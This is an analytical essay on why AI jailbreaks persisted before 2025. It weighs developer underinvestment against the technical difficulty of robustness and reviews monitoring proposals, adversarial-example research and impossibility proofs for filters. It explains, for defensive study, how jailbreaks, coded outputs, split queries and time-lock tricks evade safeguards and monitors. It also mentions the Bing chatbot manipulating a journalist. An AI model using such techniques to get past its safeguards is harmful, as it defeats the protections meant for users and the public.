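Developers had safety classifiers well before 2025. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained several on new kinds of risk and added them to its monitoring to better enforce its rules on customers who built products with the model. It did not describe using them to block dangerous answers before anyone read them. Van hamme wrote that commercial providers also ran content filters outside the model. Whatever filters were running in May 2024 did not stop AISI's attacks, which went through the same interface as ordinary customers' software.

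Another proposal, which went further than anything developers had announced, was to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that a jailbroken model would have no dangerous knowledge to reveal. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued in a December 2022 comment that OpenAI could have removed the content it didn't want but found it easier to train on everything and suppress the bad parts afterward. The reader suggested training a model, checking whether it gave forbidden instructions, deleting whatever text had taught it to, and repeating the process, but thought this would be practical only once developers could afford to train large models many times. Filtering also removes knowledge that doctors and biologists need, which makes it an extreme case of over-refusal.

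Another proposal was to monitor users closely and ban the dangerous ones. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, first posted in January 2024, described such a system in detail and argued that it would work with models no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2. It also conceded that the measures would take real work and might not happen by default, and called for experiments to test whether they were viable.

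Developers had the parts of a stronger defense before 2025, but nobody had publicly shown that the parts would work together against people trying to defeat them. The best evidence that developers could have done better came afterward. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that AISI found universal jailbreaks harder to find, though every system it tested still had some weakness. That improvement supports the underinvestment explanation only to the extent that companies achieved it with methods they could have used in 2023. If it took new research, the companies may still have underinvested, but in research rather than in deployment.

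### Why tolerance suited the companies

Van hamme said that companies do not care about jailbreaking. Attackers can download a model without refusals, as he pointed out, so a company that made its own chatbot much harder to jailbreak might prevent little crime. But he expected the indifference to be temporary, because the risks would grow as people gave models control over payments, communication and software. His firm sells monitoring of AI systems, so it benefits if customers conclude that the model companies won't protect them.

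Stricter refusals also make a product worse. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave an early example in his December 2022 essay on ChatGPT. When asked, the chatbot would not say plainly that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one. Alexander thought that trainers were going in a circle, since punishing unhelpful answers would produce more false ones, punishing false answers would produce more offensive ones, and so on. Every user runs into mistakes like this, but very few are hurt by a stranger's jailbreak, and those who are hurt may not be customers.

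Companies were also in a hurry. Fortune (2023) described them as battling for an early edge in what could become a lucrative part of search engines and other products. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Its system card listed "racing dynamics" as a danger that could lower safety standards across the industry. Forecasters consulted by OpenAI predicted that delaying GPT-4's release by another six months would reduce this danger. OpenAI had by then spent six months on safety work, partly, it said, because of the same worry.

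Those six months count against the view that OpenAI did nothing, but they fit the milder claim that it spent until its own interest was satisfied and left the remaining risk to others.

### Whether OpenAI tried hard and failed

Alexander's essay contains the strongest early argument against this explanation. He observed that whenever a company released a chatbot, journalists tried to trick it into saying something racist and wrote about it when they succeeded. OpenAI badly wanted to avoid such stories. It put what he called a "truly remarkable amount of effort" into the problem, using the best methods its researchers knew, but users got around its safeguards almost at once. If a company cannot prevent the failure it most wants to prevent, low stakes cannot explain that failure. Alexander concluded that the leading AI companies did not know how to control their systems.

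The New Statesman reported in December 2022 that users could easily bypass ChatGPT's filters and elicit racist output. Writers at the legal and national security site Lawfare repeatedly got the chatbot to produce antisemitic text. They treated the restriction on such text as a proxy for its other rules, reasoning that anyone who could get past one restriction could presumably get past those on suicide or bomb-making.

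Alexander acknowledged that OpenAI had not released details of its effort, so he inferred it from how much the company seemed to care. The one method he could see was training the model on people's judgments of its answers. His essay calls this "the dumbest possible short-term strategy" and says the company had "no incentive to pivot" from it until it failed. The reader who proposed filtering the training data made much the same point. Even if OpenAI spent heavily on this method, jailbreaks would have persisted at least partly because the company had little reason to look for others.

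Alexander's one piece of quantitative evidence is also less discouraging than it sounds. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained a story-writing model to avoid violence and needed about 6,000 examples of failure to halve its failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again and that the rate might never reach zero. But if each further 6,000 did halve it, 60,000 examples would cut the rate about a thousandfold, which a large company could easily afford. His pessimism is justified only if examples become less useful as training goes on, or if clever users keep finding failures that the examples don't cover. Redwood's experience supports the second possibility, because by his account skilled users could always get past the training.

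Alexander also predicted that OpenAI would fix its public relations problem within months or years, after which only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives could break the chatbot and everyone else would use it as intended. Seventeen months later, AISI needed only basic attacks to break every model whose safeguards it tested. Either the companies had found the job harder than he expected, or they no longer cared about it as much as he thought.

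Which reading is right depends on whether embarrassment gave companies enough reason to spend heavily. It certainly did them some harm. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, noted in Communications of the ACM that the language model Galactica was withdrawn in late 2022 after three days in public. He thought guardrails were the main difference between it and ChatGPT, since Galactica would produce garbage with almost no effort from the user. A few months later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times journalist that his wife did not love him and that he should be with the chatbot instead. Fortune reported the episode alongside an admission from OpenAI that its training process was "imperfect".

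Jailbreaks embarrass a company less than failures in ordinary use do. Readers blame the company when a chatbot insults someone who asked an ordinary question, but many blame the user when the user spent hours tricking it. Each new screenshot of a jailbreak is also probably less newsworthy than the one before. A company that wanted to avoid embarrassment would therefore train its model until ordinary users rarely saw anything terrible, and would gain much less from training it further. This fits AISI's 2024 finding that most models usually refused harmful questions asked directly but gave in to a simple attack.

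The difficulty explanation predicts the same pattern, because a harmful request in plain words is much easier to recognize than a disguised one. Companies did risk embarrassment, but that was the wrong kind of stake to test what they could do against a determined attacker. Alexander showed that moderate effort with a single method had failed, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he drew.

### Catching the user instead of securing the model

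Redwood Research's proposal challenges an assumption behind much of this argument, that a developer who fails to stop jailbreaks has failed to stop misuse. Redwood began by considering how a chatbot might help with a biological weapon. The likely user is a small team without top expertise that keeps getting stuck. It would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers, which would give the developer hundreds of chances to notice.

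The plan was to remove detailed biology from the main model and offer it through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price, to people who had proved their identity with a passport or similar document. Several different AI monitors would check the conversations. Specialists would examine the most suspicious ones, and the company would ban anyone who sought help with a weapon and refer them to the FBI. It would also ban people merely for trying to jailbreak the model, so that an attacker could not learn by trial and error.

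The monitors would not need to be very good. Suppose that they flag only 5% of a skilled attacker's dangerous queries and that the attacker needs 100 answers. The chance of catching the attacker before the end is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

In this example, the company can afford to have people check one query in a thousand. A service with a million queries a day would need a thousand daily checks, which about ten full-time reviewers could do at five minutes each. That is a small expense for a large AI company, but the reviewers would have to know enough biology to recognize a weapon.

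The chance of detection depends heavily on how many answers an attacker needs. It falls to about 79% with 30 answers and about 40% with ten. Redwood Research acknowledged that a few very good answers might be enough but doubted that this would help a would-be bioterrorist much. It also considered what would happen if more than 200 people tried, in which case one would probably get through. It proposed that a company with more than three open FBI investigations into its users should shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

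The calculation also treats each query as an independent chance of detection. An attacker with one technique that reliably fools the monitors would face a risk closer to a single 5% chance than to a hundred of them. AISI's attacks on the models themselves generalized in this way, with one attack working on nearly every question. Redwood Research hoped that several dissimilar monitors, some seeing only part of each exchange, would make such a technique hard to find without getting banned first. It also wanted the developer's testers to practice on a homemade copy of the system, as a careful attacker would.

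The proposal tolerated much more misuse for cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a chatbot does damage mainly by making their labor cheaper, and a company might let through 100,000 criminal queries and still keep the harm below $100 million. But the company could not separate hacking from ordinary programming the way it could separate out virology, and checking every programmer's identity might be impractical. Customers might also object to strangers reading their work.

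If Redwood Research was right, a developer worried about catastrophe should have funded identity checks, monitoring, expert reviewers and contacts with the police before funding work on a model that resists every jailbreak. Such a developer would still have failed AISI's 2024 test, which measured whether the models answered and whether their answers stayed accurate, but not whether a company would have caught the person asking. Some of the apparent neglect before 2025 could in principle have been a sensible choice to put those other measures first. But OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 mentions monitoring only in general terms, and Redwood Research was describing what companies should build, without claiming that any had.

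The plan also doesn't address models that people can download and run themselves. In the discussion of the original post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a reader asked what would happen as dangerous open models became cheaper to produce. The reply expressed hope that their release could be prevented, but no company can do that by spending more on its own safeguards.

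## The case that robustness is hard, from the record of failed defenses

Companies can neglect a defense only if someone knows how to build it, and many researchers doubt that anyone does. Their argument from experience has four premises. First, a jailbreak is an adversarial example, an input tuned to make a model produce a wrong output. Second, image classifiers, the longest-studied case, still fail under attack after more than a decade of work. Third, language models are harder to protect than image classifiers. Fourth, published defenses for language models keep failing when testers adapt their attacks to them. If all four are right, a developer that spent heavily on defenses in 2023 would probably have ended up with another one that failed.

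### Adversarial examples

A very simple image classifier might label small photos "cat" or "dog". Each photo is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 giving the strength of red, green and blue at every point. The classifier adds some of the numbers, subtracts the others, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose a photo of a cat scores 20. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 0.03 typically moves the total by less than 2, because most of the changes cancel out. But someone who knows which numbers the classifier subtracts can raise those by 0.03 and lower the rest. Every change then lowers the total, which drops by about 92, and the classifier answers "dog" even though a person would still see a cat.

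Real classifiers are far more complicated, but a computer with access to one can still work out whether to raise or lower each number. A jailbreak resembles the altered photo because the model handles the ordinary version correctly but fails on a version that somebody searched for.

The resemblance may not cover every jailbreak. A forum post, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, distinguishes attacks like the one on the photo from attacks that exploit gaps in what the training specified. For example, training on ordinary questions and answers does not settle what a model should do when a user claims an emergency and asks for forbidden help. The post recommends separate solutions for the two kinds of attack. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes a different objection, that a jailbroken model often seems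 to know the rule it is breaking, whereas nothing suggests that the fooled classifier knows it is looking at a cat. When a jailbreak succeeds because the developer never made the rule clear, the history of image classifiers is a poor guide, and writing better rules might be an easy fix.

### The record on images

Researchers usually test image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. The attacker may change each color value by at most 8 out of 255, or about 3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 classifiers hardened against this attack and published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust gets 93.6% of ordinary images right but only 75.28% of attacked ones. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of ordinary images right, but attacks of this kind can usually defeat undefended classifiers completely.

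Hardening also makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. On average, the 98 models score about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier on these images, and about 8 points below undefended models of the same or a similar design. This affects users who never attack anything, much as over-refusal does in a chatbot. On a harder benchmark with 100 categories, the average hardened model correctly classifies only 67% of unaltered images and 32% of attacked ones.

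Perfect accuracy under attack is probably out of reach for people as well as classifiers, because some attacks damage the image itself. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small test in which people, with GPT-4 as an extra participant, looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that a leading classifier got wrong under attack. The researchers judged 727 of these images invalid as tests and estimated average human accuracy under attack at about 90%, close to the limit they had projected for classifiers. By that standard, the best classifier is about 15 points short of what is possible, though it is about 25 points short of a perfect score.

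*Trading Inference Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, quotes a harsher verdict from a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who has broken many published defenses: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Raising robustness from almost nothing to 75% is progress, but it does not provide security, because an attacker who can choose among several photos will soon find one that works.

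The number of papers is also a poor measure of how hard people tried. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues blamed much of the slow progress on researchers who pursued better benchmark results without testing their defenses rigorously. Many defenses worked only because the attacks used to test them lacked information about how they operated. Later testers broke most of them, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defense came out. Spending years on defenses that could have been ruled out in a week shows little about what the same effort could achieve if it were better directed. The underinvestment explanation could therefore still be right if the shortage was of good research.

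### The record on Go

The board game Go is a cleaner test, since its rules are exact and every game has a winner. The program KataGo plays it better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program that researchers trained solely to beat programs like KataGo. The adversary won by exploiting KataGo's weakness in handling groups of stones that form a loop, even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help.

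KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they began a small share of KataGo's games against itself from positions that showed the weakness, and they added more positions as players found new variations. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary beat the strongest version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games, using an entirely different trick in which KataGo kept giving away two stones. KataGo examined 512 positions per move in those games, and the trick worked less well against deeper search. A stronger version from May 2024 also lost to new adversaries. Both versions had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the one researchers had tested before.

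This is strong evidence that great ability does not by itself make a system robust, because no human could beat these programs by playing normally. It is weaker evidence about whether a larger investment would have worked, because the fix that failed was small. At first, only 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from the special positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did.

### Why language is harder

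*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made an already hard problem harder. Its coauthors include Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both known for breaking defenses. Its main point is that defending image models was hard, but the problem had an exact goal and a limit on the attacker, and the language problem has neither.

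The limit helps the defender greatly. Even within the rules of CIFAR-10, an attacker can alter a typical photo in more than 10^3,000 ways, but a photo of a cat still shows a cat in nearly all of them, so the developer knows the right answer and can train on it. In language, even a small change can alter the right answer. Replacing "rats" with "relatives" in a question about poison changes only one word but also changes the right answer, while a complete rewording may leave it the same. An attacker can also use text of any length and spread a request over a long conversation. Carlini, quoted in Willison (2024), said there are "a million and one ways" to ask the same question.

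The goal is just as vague. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and developers set different rules. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out that some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a benchmark lowers a model's robustness score because its developer chose different rules. Rando and colleagues added that non-experts can't easily tell whether a model's bomb instructions would work.

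Tests usually rely on another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that works on the model can also cause the judge to make a mistake. If a developer filters answers with the same judge that the testers use, the defense will get a perfect score even though every harmful answer the judge misses still gets through.

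Without an exact goal, nobody can build a defense on firm principles either. For images, researchers could sometimes prove that a model would resist every permitted change, though the methods mostly failed to scale to large datasets or took a great deal of computing. For language models, Rando and colleagues saw little hope of anything similar. Developers train against attacks that have already worked, add outside classifiers, or alter the input at random before the model reads it, and none of these yields a level of security that anyone can calculate. (Whether mathematics rules out a complete defense is a separate question.)

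Not all of the differences favor the attacker. A computer can search efficiently for the best change to a photo because pixel values vary smoothly. Words don't vary that way, so in early 2025 people were still better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks, and even a tester with no limits on the input needed a lot of manual work. Both groups saw this as a problem, because a defender who can't find strong attacks automatically can't train against them, and weak attacks make a model look safer than it is. But the manual work also makes attacks more expensive. That advantage for the defender may not last, since Anthropic's automated attacker did well against Opus 4.7 in 2026.

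Rando and colleagues also reported an argument that jailbreaks are the simpler problem. An image classifier must still recognize dogs, so it can't be defended by dropping that category, but a chatbot could in principle refuse to explain nerve agents to anyone in any context. This is a fair point about a few subjects that hardly any legitimate user needs, but it is much weaker for dual-use subjects such as computer security.

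### Attackers who adapt to the defense

The two results on Fable 5 showed that a defense that stops every published jailbreak may still fail against a new one. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies how the defense works and designs an attack against it, as a serious adversary would.

This kind of test broke most of the defenses for image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues cited early signs of the same pattern in language models, where small changes to existing attacks broke defenses that had looked strong. They also warned that adaptive tests of language models take much more human effort, so researchers will be tempted to skip them. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past twelve published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defenses had reported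 attack success rates near zero.

The people who built these defenses were trying to stop jailbreaks, so indifference does not easily explain this record. But they were mostly testing one technique at a time, usually with much less money than a leading AI company has. Publishing incentives matter too. A 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine learning conference, criticized jailbreak research for becoming a contest for slightly higher success rates, with paper after paper reworking known weaknesses. Under those conditions, we may learn no more from a hundred failed defenses than from ten.

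### Two causes of failure in refusal training

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why refusal training fails. One cause is that helpfulness can conflict with safety. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text smoothly, but also to refuse some requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can create a situation where refusing means failing at something the model has learned very thoroughly. The DAN prompts worked roughly this way, by making a harmful answer part of a game the model was instructed to play.

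The other cause is that safety training covers fewer situations than the model's capabilities do. Pretraining draws on an enormous range of text, while refusal training uses a much smaller set of examples that somebody had to think of. Suppose the library from the earlier example trains its chatbot not to reveal the endings of novels, using only English examples. Someone who asks in Finnish may get the murderer's name without trying to trick the chatbot, because it learned Finnish in pretraining but never learned to apply the rule in that language.

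Spending more affects the two causes differently. A developer can close gaps in coverage by paying for more examples in more languages and formats, although each new ability the model gains requires further coverage. More examples will not remove the conflict with helpfulness, because a model that always put caution first would refuse many legitimate requests. Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models alone to solve either problem. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a standard that a small set of sample refusals does not meet.

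Researchers have since found that models given extra training in reasoning on harmless subjects, such as mathematics and code, began to reason their way around their own refusals when they received harmful requests. No one had worded the requests cleverly, so this is not a jailbreak in the usual sense, but it means that a developer can lose robustness as a side effect of making a model better at something else. So the developer has to check the safety training, and perhaps repeat it, after every improvement.

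### Whether larger models resist better

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2024, tested whether larger language models are more robust. The researchers trained models of different sizes from the same family on four classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email. They then added ten fragments of text to each input and counted the wrong answers. Wrong answers were easy to identify because a spam email is still spam with a few odd fragments at the end.

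Without any defense, larger models tended to resist attacks better, but the effect was weak and inconsistent. Two checkpoints of the same model, saved at slightly different points late in pretraining, could differ more in robustness than two models that differed twofold in size, and sometimes more than two that differed tenfold. Training seems to find one of many solutions that work equally well on ordinary inputs, and whether that solution also resists attacks is largely luck.

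Adversarial training gave clearer results. The researchers began with 2,000 ordinary examples and added 200 attacked ones in each round. Larger models learned faster from these and ended up more robust. In judging film reviews, after ten rounds, a stronger version of the attack used in training succeeded less than 20% of the time against the larger models and about 50% of the time against the smaller ones. When the researchers trained models only against a crude random attack and then tested them with a much better one, only the larger models had gained any protection. The larger models may have learned something general, such as to ignore strange text at the end of a message, while the smaller ones learned only the particular examples.

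That last result is the most encouraging for developers, because it suggests that gaps in coverage matter less when a model can extend a rule to cases it has not seen. But larger models need proportionally more compute to train this way, and all the attacks added text in the same place. In later experiments by Howe and colleagues, the attacker kept its compute advantage at every model size.

Evidence from commercial models points the same way. Davies compared the general ability of leading models with their resistance to his team's jailbreaks and found a weak positive relationship, with ability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He credited far larger gains to company spending.

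### What a benchmark leaves out

Researchers test the defenses of CIFAR-10 classifiers under conditions that no company would accept. The designers publish the weights, attackers can study them for as long as they like, and nobody repairs the classifier after the test begins. Researchers set these conditions to measure how strong the classifier is by itself, because a system that depends on keeping its design secret becomes vulnerable once the secret gets out.

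A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can monitor accounts, ban offenders and replace classifiers when they fail. A search for jailbreaks that is easy to run on a researcher's computer may be impractical against such a service, even if the model itself is no more robust.

Layered safeguards help less if they share a weakness. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks will together stop 99% if their failures are independent, but only 90% if they fail on the same inputs. An adaptive attacker will look for inputs that defeat both. The ICLR post conceded that deployed systems were becoming more robust in practice and credited this mostly to closed systems with many parts. It argued that worst-case robustness remained unsolved, since people had broken every system in some way. It added that closed systems make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone understands the problem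 better.

A test proposed in a LessWrong thread may be the best way to settle how much weight the laboratory record deserves. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, started the thread, which was about whether making language models resist jailbreaks would help with aligning more advanced AI. One commenter thought it would, mainly because the problem looked so hard that anybody who solved it must have learned something new. Someone replied that International Mathematical Olympiad problems had looked very hard too, and models had solved them. The commenter answered that models had done so largely by scaling up known methods, whereas the only remedy anyone had found for adversarial examples was to train against them, and even that didn't really work. The commenter did not expect known methods and more effort to produce a fully reliable defense against jailbreaks, but promised to change their mind if that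 happened.

Such a defense would refute the difficulty explanation in both its forms. Its absence would prove much less, because the underinvestment explanation doesn't claim that more effort would make defenses fully reliable, only that it would make jailbreaks take more resources than most attackers have. The safety classifiers that developers deployed for biology in 2025 are a fairer test of what more effort on known methods can achieve, because classifiers were already familiar and companies finally had a strong reason to work on them.

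## What the impossibility proofs show

Since 2023, several groups have tried to prove mathematically that no defense can stop every jailbreak. If they are right, even a developer with unlimited money could not eliminate all jailbreaks. How strongly this supports the difficulty explanation depends on what each group assumed and what it proved.

### Why a rare behavior differs from an absent one

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model trained to behave well as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before the user types anything, the bad source has a small weight α and the good source has weight 1 − α. Each sentence of the prompt then shifts these weights, and a sentence that the bad source is far more likely to produce raises the bad source's weight.

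The theorem requires α to be above zero. It also requires the two sources to differ enough that each further sentence typical of the bad source adds, on average, at least β to the logarithm of the odds in its favor, which multiplies those odds by e^β. Finally, the bad source must stay bad whatever the prompt. On a scale from −1 for the worst sentence to +1 for the best, its average score never rises above some negative number γ. Under these assumptions, for any small ε, there is a prompt of

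(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

In the proof, the odds of the bad source start at about α and grow by a factor of e^β with each sentence, so the two sources have equal weight after roughly (log 1/α)/β sentences. The other terms in the bound account for the extra sentences needed to make the bad source dominate. If α is exactly zero, the odds stay at zero and the theorem does not apply. This is why Wolf and colleagues distinguished sharply between training that makes a behavior rare and training that removes it.

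In experiments on Llama 2, a family of models with public weights, they estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. With log 1/α at 18, the bad source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. If β is 5 and ε is 0.01, a prompt of about five sentences is enough. Further training that makes the behavior a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Generating a thousand answers to every question and showing the user only the best one adds the same amount, although it takes a thousand times as much computing. A limit on prompt length would help only if it were very strict. To make the guaranteed prompt longer than a thousand sentences, the developer would have to get α below 10^−2,000.

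These figures seem to favor the strong form of the difficulty explanation, but they measure the length of the prompt, not the work of finding it. If that work grew in proportion to length, making the behavior a thousand times rarer would increase it by about 30%. If the attacker had to guess blindly, each extra sentence would multiply the number of candidates by an enormous factor. Wolf and colleagues built working prompts for a Llama 2 chat model, using a copy they had retrained to behave badly in place of the bad source. Someone attacking a model on a company's servers has no such copy, and the theorem does not show how well a substitute would work.

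The guarantee is also limited to the average score of one sentence, which only has to approach γ, and γ could be −0.2. A criminal who needs forty accurate steps needs much more than that. The theorem covers only a model with fixed weights and no classifier monitoring it.

Wolf and colleagues found that the chat model's β was about five times that of the same model before safety training. They conjectured that this training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though they left the question open. If the conjecture is true, it would weaken the underinvestment explanation.

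### Judging text by its meaning

A developer can respond by putting a filter around the model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined filters that judge text by its meaning, such as by whether a piece of code is malware. They began with Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

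A perfect malware checker cannot exist. Given any harmless program A, one can write a second program that runs A and does something malicious once A finishes. The second program is malware in effect only if A eventually finishes, so a perfect checker would determine whether A ever does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

Glukhov and colleagues conceded that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to models that produce text of limited length. They pointed to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also concerns programs, and many dangerous answers, such as recipes, are not programs. It rules out only a checker that is always right, so a cautious filter can still block every program that it cannot confirm is safe.

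*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, if a model can output any text, a perfect filter exists only when some procedure can always determine whether a text is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition. If a policy does not, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. Those could still be very few of the texts people actually request, so the result does not show how much over-refusal users would encounter. The paper also identifies a way around this limit. A monitor that watches a running program and can stop each action can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions.

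Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result for texts of limited length. For example, a reader could agree on a code with the library's chatbot in which "the library opens at nine" means that the gardener did it. Under their requirement, a filter that blocks a text must also block every coded version that the recipient can decode. Since any innocent sentence might be the coded form of a forbidden one, a filter that sees only the answer must block everything or nothing. The result assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user chooses. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that it does not cover filters that read the question together with the answer. They did not consider filters that read the model's internal signals, as the probe on Fable 5 does.

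Harmless answers can also be combined into a harmful one. For example, a reader could ask whether each of eight suspects has an alibi, in a separate conversation for each. Each answer looks innocent, but together they identify the murderer. A filter that sees only one conversation at a time cannot prevent this, even if it judges each conversation perfectly. However, the attacker has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. Someone who can do this for a weapons project probably already has much of the relevant expertise.

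In the most extreme case, a filter allows only two answers, and a sufficiently capable model could still leak any text at one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations. This is possible in theory, but a company that monitors its accounts would have many chances to notice. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat the matter as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, which is close to what Redwood Research proposed for biology.

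### Filters that run faster than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters that have less time than the model they guard. Its main result depends on time-lock puzzles. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a set number of steps that must be done in order, so extra processors do not speed it up.

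The classic puzzle uses repeated squaring. For example, squaring 2 ten times, and keeping only the remainder on division by 77 after each squaring, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and because 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 6 × 10, the answer is the same as 2^4. If 77 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits long, people who don't already know its two factors can't find them in a reasonable time, so they have to do all the squarings. Cryptographers believe that no faster method exists, but they have not proved it.

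The theorem applies to any source of sufficiently varied, innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles are secure, there is a second source whose prompts make some model M′ produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell the two sources apart. In the proof, each prompt from the second source hides a request in what look like a writer's ordinary random choices. The request is locked in a time-lock puzzle that M′ has time to solve but the filter does not.

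In the formal version, "much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, where *t* is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is some number below 1 that the theorem does not specify. If ε were one half, a puzzle of a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. The theorem does not cover a filter that always takes 1% as long as the model, though the puzzle might well defeat it too.

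The theorem also proves only that some model of this kind exists. For any ordinary model, Ball and colleagues can describe a modified version that behaves the same on almost all innocent prompts but also looks for puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot works this way. The theorem shows that a fast filter cannot come with a guarantee that holds for every model if it cannot look inside the model. This is narrower than the reading in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which was that jailbreaks will always exist if developers devote less computing to safety than to capability.

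Ball and colleagues admitted that their model may be contrived but argued that contrived flaws have a history of becoming real. They cited the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain, through a weakness that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. A separate paper from October 2025, described in Quanta Magazine, provides better evidence. The researchers got forbidden answers past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by exploiting the same gap in power between filter and model. Their lead author said they had not used any cryptography, so a somewhat stronger filter might have stopped them.

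Ball and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for filters that check answers, which holds even when the filter runs longer than the model. But it assumes that neither the model nor the filter has access to whatever determines the harm. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They noted that a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize in an answer. An expert can usually recognize instructions that a criminal could follow, so this result matters less for most jailbreaks than for a model that misleads its own users.

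### Impossible to perfect and cheap to break

Later proofs reach similar conclusions by other routes. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no defense wrapped around a model can remove every failure if it must also treat similar prompts similarly and keep the model useful. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. He argued that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets around them. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, said in announcing his result that such a prompt always exists and "it's just a matter of finding it".

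The two explanations for persistent jailbreaks disagree about how much work it takes to find one, and none of these proofs gives an estimate in hours or dollars. Even if a jailbreak must exist, finding it could take a century. The theorems apply equally to every subject, so they cannot explain why AISI's testers needed hours to find jailbreaks for biology but only minutes for other harmful requests on the same model, or why any jailbreak could be found that quickly.

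We can learn little from an impossibility proof about how hard a system is to break. Rice's theorem, for example, means that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, but this applies both to programs that amateurs can break and to programs that are very hard to break. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Vassilev said that previously unknown flaws in conventional software have been hard to find and exploit, often requiring the resources of a nation-state.

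The comparison with software is somewhat too favorable to language models. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and some engineers design small programs to make such a proof possible. Rando and colleagues doubted that this approach would work for language models. The software record therefore shows that a system can be hard to break without being perfect, but it doesn't show that developers can make language models that hard to break.

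The proofs mainly support the weak form of the difficulty explanation. They give little support to the strong form, because they don't establish how much harder attacks become as developers spend more on defence. They also don't count against underinvestment, even if full robustness is impossible, as some developers concede it probably is. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, repair what turns up and limit the damage, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He warned that this could be expensive. The underinvestment explanation claims that developers could have done roughly this work.

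Ball and colleagues' result does bear on cost. Developers like filters because they are cheap to run and let a company fix a jailbreak without retraining the model. The theorem concerns this kind of filter. It would not cover a filter as capable as the model, but that filter would cost about as much to run as the model, and the developer would also have to ensure that the filter itself behaved. Ball and colleagues asked why anyone would then keep the untrusted model at all.

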